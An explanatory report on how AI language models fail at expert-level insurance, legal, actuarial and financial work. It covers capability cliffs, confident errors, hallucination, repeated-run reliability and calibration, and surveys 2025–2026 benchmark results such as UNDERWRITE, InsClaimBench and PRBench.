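# How AI language models fail on expert-level work in insurance, law, finance and medicine, and how firms can prevent confident errors

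## What is a capability cliff in professional work?

A capability cliff is a sharp drop in an AI model's reliability when a request becomes slightly more specialised or difficult. It matters most in fields such as insurance, law, finance and medicine, where everyday work includes both questions that any trainee could answer and questions that need a specialist, and the two can look much alike.

Language models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to write new text, a piece at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that training adjusts the strength of connections inside a network until the output improves. Nobody writes the rules of insurance or tax into the models by hand. The report says leading systems now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, which they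 could not reliably do when ChatGPT launched three years earlier. They still sometimes give false information and fail at some basic tasks.

In a chat, a language model's answer has no effect until somebody reads it. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it use tools. It can search a claims database, read the result, ask the user for a missing fact, search again and then file a decision. If it makes an error, it can alter a record or send a customer an incorrect letter before anyone checks its work.

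### A routine question and an expert one

"What is a deductible?" is a routine question. Under a standard American homeowners form, the Insurance Services Office's *HO 00 03 03 22* (2021), the insurer pays only the part of a loss above the deductible, up to the policy's limit, so it pays $9,000 on a $10,000 loss with a $1,000 deductible. If two deductibles apply, only the higher one counts. The answer does not depend on the state where the house is or how the damage happened.

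Now suppose that a pipe bursts upstairs on the night a river floods the ground floor, and the owner asks whether the policy covers the damage. The question is hardly longer and uses no harder words, but it is an expert-level request, meaning a task that a qualified practitioner would need training, judgment or firm-specific rules to complete.

The form covers accidental discharge of water from household plumbing. It excludes flood "regardless of any other cause or event contributing concurrently or in any sequence", wording that lawyers call an anti-concurrent cause clause. Someone who stops reading at the pipe provision will say the damage is covered, and someone who stops at the exclusion will say it isn't. Both answers overlook a sentence two pages before the exclusion, which makes its paragraphs on surface and underground water inapplicable where the water came from a covered pipe leak.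 This exception helps a claim for damage from the pipe's water but not from the river's, so the adjuster needs to know which water reached which part of the house. The claim for the bedroom ceiling, wetted only by the pipe, is good. The claim for the kitchen floor, soaked by both, will probably fail if nobody can divide the damage.

That "probably" depends on the state. *The Efficient Proximate Cause Doctrine* (Laughlin, 2021) reports that most American jurisdictions that have taken a position enforce these clauses, though some refuse. In one treatise's survey of 43 jurisdictions, 22 had no definitive view. Mississippi's Supreme Court took a middle position in a case about wind and flood, holding that the clause does not apply to wind damage that a jury can tell apart from water damage (Insurance Journal, 2009). Connecticut was among the undecided states, but a federal judge there, Sarala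 Nagala, has since enforced such a clause in *Dalmac Realty LLC v. Scottsdale Insurance Company* (2025). She ruled against an owner who blamed a burst water line for the shifting soil that damaged a building. Her ruling does not settle Connecticut law, because she sits on a federal trial court.

Small differences in policy wording matter as much. In *Auto-Owners Insurance Company v. Excelsior Westbrook III, LLC* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit upheld the denial of a claim for about $1.75 million after a pipe broke beneath a commercial building in Kansas. The loss fell under the policy's exclusion for underground water, even though there was no flood. The policy had an exception for water damage from broken plumbing, but it applied only to the separate exclusion for wear and tear.

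### How an answer goes wrong

A confident failure is a wrong answer given with no sign of doubt. For example, if a policy covers burst pipes only under certain conditions, answering "Yes, your policy covers burst pipes" would be a confident failure, and so would a flat no.

Hallucination is content that a model presents as fact but that is invented or unsupported by its sources. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the models to students who guess plausible answers to hard exam questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adopts a distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the user's documents or instructions.

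Professional work gives models many opportunities to make faithfulness errors. Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, tested models on the rules of a fictional insurer. When asked to recommend products, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano (both since superseded), named products missing from the insurer's guidelines 58 to 66% of the time. All of these products are common in the industry, but this insurer didn't sell them.

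The unqualified yes about the burst pipe may contain no hallucination. It relies on a real clause but is wrong because of what it leaves out. A reviewer who checks only that each cited clause exists would catch an invented clause but miss this omission.

A system does better to abstain, which means declining to answer when it is too unsure, or to escalate, which means passing the case to a qualified person. In the commercial insurance prototype that *Governing the Edge* (2026) describes, certain underwriting rules act as a "hard stop" and send the submission to a human however confident the system is. This safeguard still depends on the software reading the application correctly, because the rules use facts that the software extracts.

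### Three kinds of test

Most evidence about how models perform on expert work comes from one of three formats. The oldest is the multiple-choice exam, in which a program checks each chosen answer against a key. Scoring is easy and exact, but a model that guesses among four options will score about 25%. The exam also lists the right answer among the options, while a client's letter does not.

A person or another model grades open-ended answers against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria written by experts. A rubric for the burst pipe might give four points for separating pipe damage from flood damage, three for finding the anti-concurrent cause clause, two for asking which state the house is in and one for clarity. An answer that earns all but the first four points scores 60% and still gets the claim wrong. An average rubric score of 60% therefore does not mean that 60% of the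 answers were fit to use.

Agent tasks are scored on their result. *τ-bench*, a widely used test, simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), an agent passes only if the database ends up matching the expected outcome. UNDERWRITE, an insurance test built by Dsouza and colleagues, works similarly. The agent questions a simulated underwriter, looks things up in the insurer's tables and gives a decision, which a second model compares with a reference answer. A wrong decision scores nothing, even if it is courteous and well argued. This method requires tasks with a result the testers can fix in advance, which rules out a good deal of professional judgment.

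A single overall score from any of these tests can hide the cases that matter most, so careful testers group cases into difficulty tiers and report the results for each tier separately. An easy UNDERWRITE task might require the agent to read the guidelines, ask about a property and decide whether the insurer wants the business. A difficult one requires it to translate a current industry code into its 2012 equivalent using two further tables, find out whether small-business status depends on the applicant's staff numbers or revenue, and then apply the right threshold.

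The same model can also answer the same request differently each time. Pass^k measures the share of tasks a system gets right on all of k repeated attempts. Two agents can each be right 90% of the time and have different pass^4 scores. If the first always gets the same 90% of claims right and the same 10% wrong, its pass^4 is still 90%. If the second has an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt at every claim, its pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The first agent's failures are predictable, so a firm can find the claims it gets wrong and route them to a person.

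*τ-bench* (2024) introduced the measure and a way to estimate it from a limited number of runs. For a task with c successes in n runs, the estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, and the overall score is the average across all tasks. With three successes in four runs and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimate is 50%. The similarly named pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so pass@2 on the same runs would be 100%.

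The gap between the two measures can be large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once and 17.60% every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, since superseded, solved an average of 58.31% on a single attempt and 46.89% on all 20.

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 90 are correct, it is well calibrated on them; if 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 points. Average calibration can also mislead. Suppose a system answers 900 routine requests and 100 expert-level ones, all at 90% confidence, and gets 855 of the routine ones and 45 of the expert ones right. It is perfectly calibrated overall, because 900 of its 1,000 answers are correct, but it gets more than half of the expert-level requests wrong.

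### Cliffs, slopes and jaggedness

Suppose two AI systems are tested on five tiers of questions, from trainee to specialist level. The first scores 95, 85, 75, 65 and 55%, and the second scores 95, 94, 92, 50 and 44%. Both average 75%. The first system's accuracy declines gradually, so a firm that tracks its error rate will notice the decline before reaching the hardest questions. The second system has a capability cliff between the third and fourth tiers, where its accuracy falls by 42 points. A firm could not predict this drop from the system's scores on the first three tiers.

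Real results seldom cover enough difficulty levels to distinguish a cliff from a slope, and which of the two is typical of expert work is disputed. In UNDERWRITE, the size of the drop depended heavily on the model. UNDERWRITE used two models to rate how surprising each correct answer was, as a rough guide to how far it depended on the fictional insurer's own rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to 100% accurate on the least surprising tasks and 66% accurate on the most surprising. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 92% to 88%. Anthropic has since replaced both. Haiku's drop of about a third is serious, but the end points alone cannot show whether it was sudden or gradual.

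Jaggedness, unlike a cliff, is uneven ability across tasks that humans find similarly difficult. A model that drafts a sound contract clause but miscounts the clauses in the contract would be jagged, even though neither task is a harder version of the other. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Usage varies, and *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) uses "jaggedness" for both unevenness across tasks and collapse at higher difficulty. Separating the two is useful because they require different tests. A tester can find a cliff by making one kind of task steadily harder, but finding jaggedness requires many kinds of task and a human standard to compare them with, which is the idea behind the jaggedness profiles proposed at Google DeepMind.

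In both cases, a professional's own sense of which questions are hard is a poor guide to where the model will fail. Errors are often what *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) calls "local" and "opaque", meaning that a user gets a correct answer to one prompt and a plausible wrong answer to another that looks much the same.

### How a cliff turns into harm

A capability cliff harms someone only if four things happen in order: the model gives a wrong answer, the answer shows no sign of being wrong, the reviewer accepts it, and the firm acts on it.

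Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 expert-level requests wrong, and 240 of those wrong answers show no sign of trouble. If reviewers accept half of the 240, the firm acts on 120 errors. If reviewers caught 90% of them, the firm would act on 24 with the same model. A better model or clearer signs of doubt in its answers would also reduce the total.

A capability cliff makes a reviewer's job especially hard. Someone who has checked 200 answers about deductibles and found every one correct has good reason to trust the next, but the next may be about the pipe and the river. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or the evidence should overrule it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that strong performance in some areas may lead users to overestimate a model's weakest abilities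 and trust it too much. The paper presents this as a hazard to design against and did not measure it. An agent can act before anyone has a chance to intervene, so there may be no reviewer at the crucial moment.

Mistakes at the last step are the expensive ones, and insurers were making them long before language models. Laughlin recounts a case that reached Washington's Supreme Court in 2017. A badly installed water heater had released carbon monoxide, and the insurer refused to defend its policyholder because the policy excluded pollution. The policy did have this exclusion, and the gas was a pollutant. But under Washington law, coverage depends on the event that set the loss in motion, here the bad installation, and nobody at the insurer had investigated the state's law. The court held that the refusal was in bad faith.

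## How well do models handle insurance underwriting and claims?

An underwriter decides whether to insure an applicant and on what terms. A claims adjuster decides whether a policy covers a loss and how much the insurer owes. In tests published in 2026, the strongest models completed about nine in ten underwriting tasks correctly and reached the right decision on about four in five claims. But the top score on a newer, harder underwriting test is about 30%, and in the claims test, even the model that judged individual rules best got at least one wrong in almost two thirds of claims.

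### Underwriting by one insurer's private rules

Dsouza and colleagues at the data company Snorkel AI built UNDERWRITE around a fictional firm, All National Insurance, which sells six lines of cover to small businesses. They wrote the firm's guidelines themselves, so the models they tested could not have learned them in training. Underwriters with an American property and casualty qualification reviewed the tasks for realism. The reviewers accepted 55% at first and 88% after revisions, and the final set of 300 includes only accepted tasks.

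The tasks cover six everyday questions, such as whether the insurer wants to insure a particular business, which industry code fits it and what deductible to offer. GPT-4.1 simulates the underwriter who needs the answer. It gives the agent at most two facts at a time and replies "I do not know" when it has no facts to give. Several of the agent's tools overlap, and the database contains industry codes from different years, as a real insurer's might.

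The paper tested 13 models, all from 2025 and since overtaken. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first, with 90.3% of tasks correct according to the results table, or 88.3% according to the text. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each scored 83.3%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 77.3%. Qwen3 235B and OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B scored lowest, at 30% each. GPT OSS 120B failed to finish 24.3% of its tasks, often because it returned an empty answer. Qwen3 235B left only 5.7% unfinished, so most of its failures were wrong answers.

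Agents made at least one error with a tool in 32% of conversations, but the number of errors poorly predicted whether the final answer was right. Recovering from errors mattered more. When agents checked whether the insurer wanted to insure a business, fixing a failed lookup had a correlation of 0.84 with getting the answer right.

Wrong answers also tended to involve fewer steps and more text, so reviewers who take a long explanation as a sign of care may trust the wrong answer. On one task, GPT-5 Nano wrote more than 7,000 tokens (pieces of words) without looking anything up and got the answer wrong, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made one lookup, wrote fewer than 400 tokens and got it right.

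A single run also overstates how reliably a model would perform for an insurer. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the tasks four times, the share they got right every time was roughly 20% lower than the share they got right in a single run. If that means 20 percentage points, Sonnet fell from about 90% to 70%. It would have fallen to 66% if its errors were independent between runs, so most of its mistakes probably occurred on different tasks each time. GPT-5 was more predictable. The same drop takes it from 83% to 63%, well above the 48% expected if its errors were independent.

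### When the right answer departs from industry practice

Some of the mistakes came from insurance information the models had learned in training. The smaller OpenAI models often recommended products that All National doesn't sell, then requested information from the underwriter that mattered only to those products. The three most accurate models rarely recommended such products.

To test how closely errors were tied to the insurer's own rules, Dsouza and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the facts of each task and the correct answer, but not the insurer's guidelines. Each model rated how surprising the answer was from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. Answers that depend on the insurer's own rules should get higher ratings than those that follow common practice. Across the models, accuracy fell sharply as surprise rose, though Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about a third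 of its accuracy and Sonnet 4.5 lost very little.

The measure is rough, since the two raters agreed only modestly, with a rank correlation of 0.34. Surprising answers may also take more work to reach, as the small-business question does, and the analysis does not separate failures caused by a long chain of lookups from those caused by an unusual rule. Still, an insurer with unusual rules has reason to expect results below the average score, especially from a small model.

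Snorkel AI had archived the benchmark by late November 2026, and its *SnorkelUnderwrite* page lists GPT-5.4, since superseded, in first place at 91%. The evaluation data is now public, so newer models may have seen it in training. The page also gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.3%, while the paper gives it 72.7% on nominally the same test. That 16-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between models ranked next to each other. It may come from the software around the model. Dsouza and colleagues spent several rounds of development trying to keep that software from distorting the scores.

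The replacement, SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0, requires models to make auditable underwriting decisions from incomplete evidence scattered across several places. The top three models were Grok 4.7 at 30.5%, GLM 5.3 at 30.4% and Nemotron 3 Ultra at 30.0%. Because the two tests have different tasks and different published leaders, the fall from 91% to about 30% does not by itself show a sharp drop in capability. It does show that a high score on the original test was poor evidence that a model could do harder underwriting.

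### From single rules to whole claims

A claims decision usually depends on many smaller judgments. *InsClaimBench* (2026) scores those judgments as well as the outcome. Its 3,780 synthetic claims cover motor, property, critical illness and medical insurance. For each claim, a model must judge about 23 rules true or false (86,656 in total). The rules feed into three broader questions: whether the contract and claimant qualify, what event caused the loss, and whether the policy covers or excludes it. If all three answers favour the claimant, the last step is to work out how much the insurer pays.

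One of its worked examples involves a patient treated during the policy's waiting period, when cover would normally not apply. The treatment followed an accident, and the policy makes an exception for accidents. The claim also meets the conditions of an exclusion. *InsClaimBench* writes the test for an exclusion as

$$X = e \wedge k \wedge v \wedge \neg z$$

The exclusion blocks payment only if the excluded fact is present (e), that fact is connected to the loss (k), the exclusion is valid (v) and no exception restores the cover (¬z). Here an exception restores the cover, so the insurer must pay. The bill is 24,000 yuan. Of this, 2,000 falls outside the policy and the patient has already recovered 10,000 elsewhere, which leaves 12,000. The policy covers half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, so the insurer owes 7,000 yuan.

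The table below gives results for six models. The "expected" column shows how often a model would get all of a claim's rules right if its errors were independent and every claim had 23 rules. An amount counts as correct only if it is within 0.01% of the reference answer, or within one yuan for small sums.

| Model | Single rules right | All rules right, expected | All rules right, actual | Payout decision right | Decision and amount right |
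|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.48% | 35% | 36.90% | 80.05% | 69.72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.58% | 28% | 31.96% | 79.29% | 73.15% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.85% | 14% | 26.43% | 76.64% | 64.88% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.48% | 13% | 15.03% | 74.23% | 47.54% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.31% | 7% | 14.68% | 80.19% | 64.26% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.13% | 4% | 26.51% | 77.46% | 69.21% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, since superseded, got 95.48% of individual rules right, but got every rule right in only 36.90% of claims. Most of the gap arises because errors accumulate across rules. A model with a 95.48% chance of getting each of 23 independent rules right would get them all right about 35% of the time (0.9548²³), so most claims can contain an error even if no single rule is especially hard.

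The same formula predicts 4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 26.51%. Lines of insurance have different numbers of rules, from about 14 for critical illness to 28 for property, but allowing for that raises the prediction only to 6%. DeepSeek's errors must therefore cluster. In claims where it made any errors, it averaged about four, compared with about 1.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Clustering leaves more claims free of mistakes and can make the errors easier to find. For example, DeepSeek got one property rule wrong in 77% of cases, which a small test would expose.

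GPT-5.6 Sol also had a weak spot in property claims, where it was wrong 44% of the time about whether a contractual exclusion applied to an expense. Its near match with the formula does not prove that its errors are independent, because uneven accuracy and clustering can shift the result in opposite directions.

To get all 23 rules right in a given share of claims, t, a model with independent errors needs a per-rule accuracy of

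$$p = t^{1/23}$$

A model needs 99.54% accuracy per rule to get every rule right in 90% of claims, and 99.96% to do so in 99% of claims. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 4.5 errors per 100 rules, so it would have to eliminate nine in ten of them to reach the 90% target. A property claim has 28 rules, so the same target requires 99.62% accuracy per rule.

A model can misjudge a rule and still reach the right payout decision. In the patient example, a model might wrongly decide that the insurer had also waived the waiting period. The accident exception already removes the waiting period, so the patient would still get the right amount. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the right payout decision in 80.05% of claims, but in about three fifths of those it had misjudged at least one rule. Some of these errors would be harmless, but others could put a false reason in a letter to the policyholder or recur in a claim where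 the rule does decide the outcome.

All six models decided medical claims less accurately than any other kind, with scores from 65.05% to 73.51%. Yet medical claims involve about 17 rules each, fewer than the 25 or so for motor claims, so the number of rules cannot fully explain the differences in accuracy either.

### Causes, changed facts and the expert baseline

All six models did worst at deciding what event had happened and whether it caused the loss, which is also the difficulty with the burst pipe and the flooded river. Their accuracy on this question ranged from 70.21% to 75.58%, while human claims experts scored 97.61%, their best result on any of the three broader questions.

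*InsClaimBench* also changed selected facts in a claim to test whether the models changed their answers accordingly. For example, a new accident date might move an event into the waiting period. When a change should have reversed the answer to one of the three broader questions, and the model had answered the original version correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to give the right new answer 29.55% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 39.98% of the time. The facts of real claims also change when a repair report or medical record arrives late.

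The models judged each rule, each broader question and the final decision in separate requests, without seeing their earlier answers. They had the text of a rule only when judging that rule. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from how the test asked its questions, although the paper describes the results as a loss of reliability along a chain of decisions. An insurer could instead put the model's rule judgments into fixed decision logic like the benchmark's own, but *InsClaimBench* did not test this.

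GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the claims, which could have made them easier for it to judge. When the researchers used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write the claims instead, no model's payout accuracy changed by more than 1.09 points for any type of insurance. This suggests that the payout scores don't depend much on which of the two models wrote the claims, but the researchers didn't run the same check on single rules, where GPT-5.6 Sol led. The files are also tidier than real ones, which may have missing pages or witnesses who disagree.

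Four claims experts, working in two pairs, reviewed about a tenth of the claim families without seeing the reference answers. They made the right payout decision in 96.79% of claims, while the best model, Kimi-K2.6, did so in 80.19% of claims across the full set. The comparison somewhat favors the experts, because they could consult the rules throughout.

The experts' scores on individual rules and whole claims are hard to reconcile. They got 93.99% of individual rules right, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol, but supposedly got every rule right in 92.46% of claims. If both figures are correct, they must have got about 80% of the rules wrong in the remaining 7.54% of claims.

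The experts' agreement with each other, about 91%, raises a similar problem. Two experts can disagree only on claims where at least one of them got a rule wrong, which is at most about 15% of the total. To produce the reported level of disagreement, they would have to differ on more than half of the rules in those claims. This could happen if experts occasionally misread whole files, but it seems more likely that the 92.46% figure is wrong or that the researchers calculated it differently without explaining how. The payout scores are a safer basis for comparing people with models.

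### Actuarial and Chinese-language tests

Actuaries price insurance and estimate how much money an insurer needs to pay future claims. Chen, Lin and Xu (2026) assembled 12,050 questions from the exam materials of 16 actuarial associations for *INS-ActBench*. They tested nine models, and GPT-5.5, since superseded, had the best overall score. Five people with actuarial training, one of them an undergraduate, answered a sample of 300 questions with textbooks, Excel and the statistical language R, but no internet access.

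| | GPT-5.5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Standard knowledge | 93.3% | 84.4% |
| Long business cases | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Spreadsheets and R code | 69.2% | 84.9% |

The business cases are harder to score well on for reasons unrelated to actuarial skill. They average 58,000 tokens, and a question can have several correct options, with credit given only for selecting all of them and no others. But the five people tested answered the same kind of questions, and they scored only about 5 points lower on the cases than on the knowledge questions, while GPT-5.5 scored 37 points lower. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, but random variation is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

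On the practical tasks, the models seldom failed to get a spreadsheet or program running. More often, they misused a function or applied the wrong actuarial method. These mistakes are hard for a reviewer to notice when the code runs and returns a plausible number.

Accuracy on the cases also depended on which association had set the question. GPT-5.5 scored 55.0% on North American cases and 43.4% on British ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern, scoring 42.3% on North American cases and 57.6% on British ones. An insurer therefore can't assume that a model that does well on one country's actuarial practice will do well on another's, or that two models with similar averages have the same weaknesses.

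Chinese researchers have built several of the larger insurance tests. CUFEInse, from the Central University of Finance and Economics, has 14,430 questions. The paper that introduced it, *Design, Results and Industry Implications of the World's First Insurance Large Language...* (2025), reports that models adapted to insurance were better suited to the work than general ones. Models were weakest at actuarial work, decision reasoning and writing compliant marketing copy.

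*INSEva* (2025) argues that insurance should be tested separately from finance because finance tests focus on growing capital, while insurers have to assess risks, set prices and settle claims. In another test, InsLogicBench, models must reason from the facts of a case and the policy's clauses to a verdict, according to *InsClaimBench*.

### Do models trained for insurance do better?

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, present the strongest case for specialised models. They trained a family of models called INS-S1 at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They first trained general models on worked insurance examples, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The training process checked responses against the correct answer when a question had one,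 and used another model to grade responses to open questions.

The largest INS-S1 model scored 90.14 on INSEva, compared with 84.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model since superseded. INS-S1 also led on CUFEInse, a university's test, by 90.03 to 85.09. The CUFEInse result deserves more weight because Ant Group produced both INS-S1 and the version of INSEva used here. The comparison leaves out every leading general model of late 2026, so it cannot show whether the specialised model still has an advantage.

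The gains were also uneven. The smaller INS-S1 model was built by further training Qwen3-32B, so the two can be compared directly. The extra training raised the score on China's actuarial exam from 75.25 to 85.50 and on claims reasoning from 71.50 to 77.50, but on underwriting reasoning only from 66.67 to 69.05.

Training also cut the smaller model's hallucination rate from 2.8% to 0.6% on a test of whether a summary sticks to the document it is given, though a model can pass that test and still apply the wrong clause. In a blind comparison on real business queries, the large INS-S1 model, after further training for that job, gave factual answers 92.47% of the time, which leaves about one answer in 13 that was not factual. A general model with the same final training gave factual answers 89.58% of the time.

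Zhu and colleagues got a larger improvement in underwriting by changing the instructions. While using a model to prepare training examples, they found that it missed rules that experts applied without writing them down. They studied its errors and rewrote the prompt three times to state those rules. Accuracy rose from 67% to 93% on their test cases and from 60.7% to 81.0% on the larger set of training examples. The second result is a better indication of how the prompt performs beyond the cases used to check it.

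## How well do models handle legal work?

Much of a lawyer's work is finding the law that governs a set of facts, applying it, and drafting documents based on the result. In late 2026 the best models got almost nine in ten short legal reasoning tasks right. They gave complete answers to a little over half of the research questions in a test written by practising lawyers. The best models met every requirement on between a fifth and just over a quarter of the tasks that involved turning a folder of documents into finished legal work.

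A sample question in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* concerns a Virginia haulier that chose two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A finance company bought the trailers and leased them to the haulier for 60 months at $2,200 a month per trailer. Four months after delivery, both compressors failed, and the manufacturer went bankrupt before honouring its warranty. The haulier has stopped paying rent and wants to know whether the law allows this.

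The haulier can't stop paying rent on the broken trailers. It picked them itself and received a copy of the purchase contract before signing, which makes the deal a "finance lease" under Virginia's commercial code. In a business finance lease, the customer's promise to pay becomes irrevocable once it accepts the goods. A client who followed an answer based on the intuition that no one has to pay for broken goods would default on a lease with $264,000 of rent.

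### Partial credit for professional questions

Testers usually grade open-ended questions like this one against a rubric. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks, 500 in law and 600 in finance, based on their own work and their clients' questions. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the tasks involve the laws of 114 countries and territories. The professionals also wrote 19,356 grading criteria, 10 to 30 per task.

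Each criterion has a weight from −10 to 10. Positive weights reward things a good answer should contain, and negative weights penalise errors. OpenAI's o4-mini, an older model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The score for a task is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion i, and $I_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. A model's overall score is its average across the tasks.

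Suppose a rubric for the trailer question gave 10 points for telling the client to keep paying, 9 for identifying a finance lease, 6 for citing the right section of the code and 3 for suggesting a claim in the manufacturer's bankruptcy, and deducted 8 for saying that the finance company guaranteed the trailers. An answer that did everything right except tell the client to keep paying would score 18 out of 28, or 64%. If it also made the error about the guarantee, it would score 36%.

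GPT-5 Pro, since superseded, had the top scores in November 2025, with 0.50 in law and 0.51 in finance. These scores are shares of rubric points, not percentages of correct answers. On the hard subsets (250 legal tasks and 300 financial ones), the best scores were 0.37 and 0.39. Some of that drop was inevitable because Akyürek and colleagues picked the tasks on which the models had scored worst.

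Experts ask the question in 53% of the legal tasks and 74% of the financial ones, and non-experts ask the rest. Akyürek and colleagues don't report separate scores for the two groups. Readers could learn little about routine work from comparing them, because even the non-experts' questions had to require substantial analysis.

Web search raised some models' scores and lowered others'. On the hard legal tasks, it raised o3's score by 4.6 points and Grok 4 Fast Reasoning's by 4.9, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 4.2. It also lowered Gemini's finance score by 5.9 points. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to models relying too heavily on outside sources instead of giving a cohesive answer. Each comparison is based on a single run, and newer models have since replaced all three.

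Overall scores also hide large differences between subjects. On criteria about advanced corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16. On a similar group of finance criteria, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.34 and the best model scored 0.76. Scale AI, which built PRBench, reports that models followed instructions well but were weak at handling uncertainty and at "supplemental insight", which includes exceptions and defences that the question didn't mention.

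Progress since then has been uneven. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 leads Scale AI's current *PRBench Legal* leaderboard with 61.23%, about 11 points above GPT-5 Pro's 49.89%. But two flagship models released in November 2026 score below GPT-5 Pro: Claude Fable 5.2 has 48.97% and GPT-6.2 Astra has 43.08%. The grader is one possible source of error. In the original study, the grader, o4-mini, agreed with experts only moderately, about as well as two experts agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.60 for the model and 0.59 for the experts.

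### Research questions with no partial credit

Vals AI, a company that tests models, marks an answer to a research question as correct only if it contains every element that the company's lawyers consider essential, about nine on average. It argues that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it can seem sound while leaving out a critical point. The AI agents it tests can search case law and the web, and have up to three hours per question.

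On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%. Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for second with 55.29%. The percentages fit a test of 208 questions, so first and second place were one question apart. Muse Spark's answers cost an average of $0.59 each, and Fable 5.1's cost $23.06. The ranking doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

These scores are far below those on *LegalBench*, an older academic collection of legal reasoning tasks. Claude Fable 5, since superseded, ranked first in Vals AI's *LegalBench* results in October 2026 with 88.56%, but it scored 49.52% on the research questions. It took about nine seconds per task on *LegalBench* and 22 minutes per task on the research questions. As with the two versions of the underwriting test, these tests are too different for the 39-point gap to establish a capability cliff, but a *LegalBench* score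 is a poor basis for choosing a research tool.

Scores varied widely by area of law. On average, models gave complete answers to 48.8% of health law questions and 15.9% of family law questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, since superseded, scored 80% in health law and 14% in family law. There were only 22 family law questions, so one answer moves a model's score by more than four points, but nearly every model on the list shows the same pattern. Family law in the United States is mostly state law, which may partly explain the gap. Vals AI found that models did best on questions about how regulations and agency guidance fit together.

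Models had the most trouble when legal authorities conflicted. These questions required them to compare states' laws, weigh disagreements between courts or work out how two sets of rules interact. Models fully answered 20.7% of them, compared with 28.4% of all questions, and every model did worse on them than on the rest. The claim involving the burst pipe and the flooded river would belong in this group, because courts differ on whether to enforce the clause that decides it.

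By contrast, questions about whether a rule was still good law were hardly more difficult than average, at 27.3%.

### From a folder of documents to finished work

Lawyers also have to write documents, such as a report on which of a company's contracts a buyer could lose in a takeover. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, has built a test of this work with 120 private tasks. Two independent testers run slightly different versions of it, so their scores are not comparable.

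Gemini 4 Argon ranked first in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, updated on 19 November 2026. It met 96.3% of the individual criteria but completed only 27.08% of the tasks, because a task counts as complete only if the work meets all of its criteria. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria and completed 16.25% of the tasks. Small error rates accumulate across a task's criteria, as they did across the rules of an insurance claim. If a task had 35 independent criteria, a model that met each of them 96.3% of the time would complete the task 27% of the time.

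Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a check for hallucinations. Three models compare the finished work with the supplied documents, and a task scores zero if the work contains a hallucination that would mislead the reader on a substantive point. The table shows some of the leading models, all at their highest listed settings.

| Model | Tasks completed without a serious hallucination | Criteria met | Serious hallucinations per task |
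|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.7 | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria but also hallucinated the most, averaging more than 1.5 serious hallucinations per task. OpenAI's legal model, Astra for Law 6.2, averaged about one per 33 tasks. A reviewer who scored both models' work against a checklist of required points would slightly prefer Muse Spark's.

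This may also explain the odd ranking on PRBench, where Muse Spark 1.3 comes first and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 18 points lower. A rubric can deduct points only for errors its author foresaw, so a model that includes more material gains points for what it gets right and often loses none for what it makes up. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

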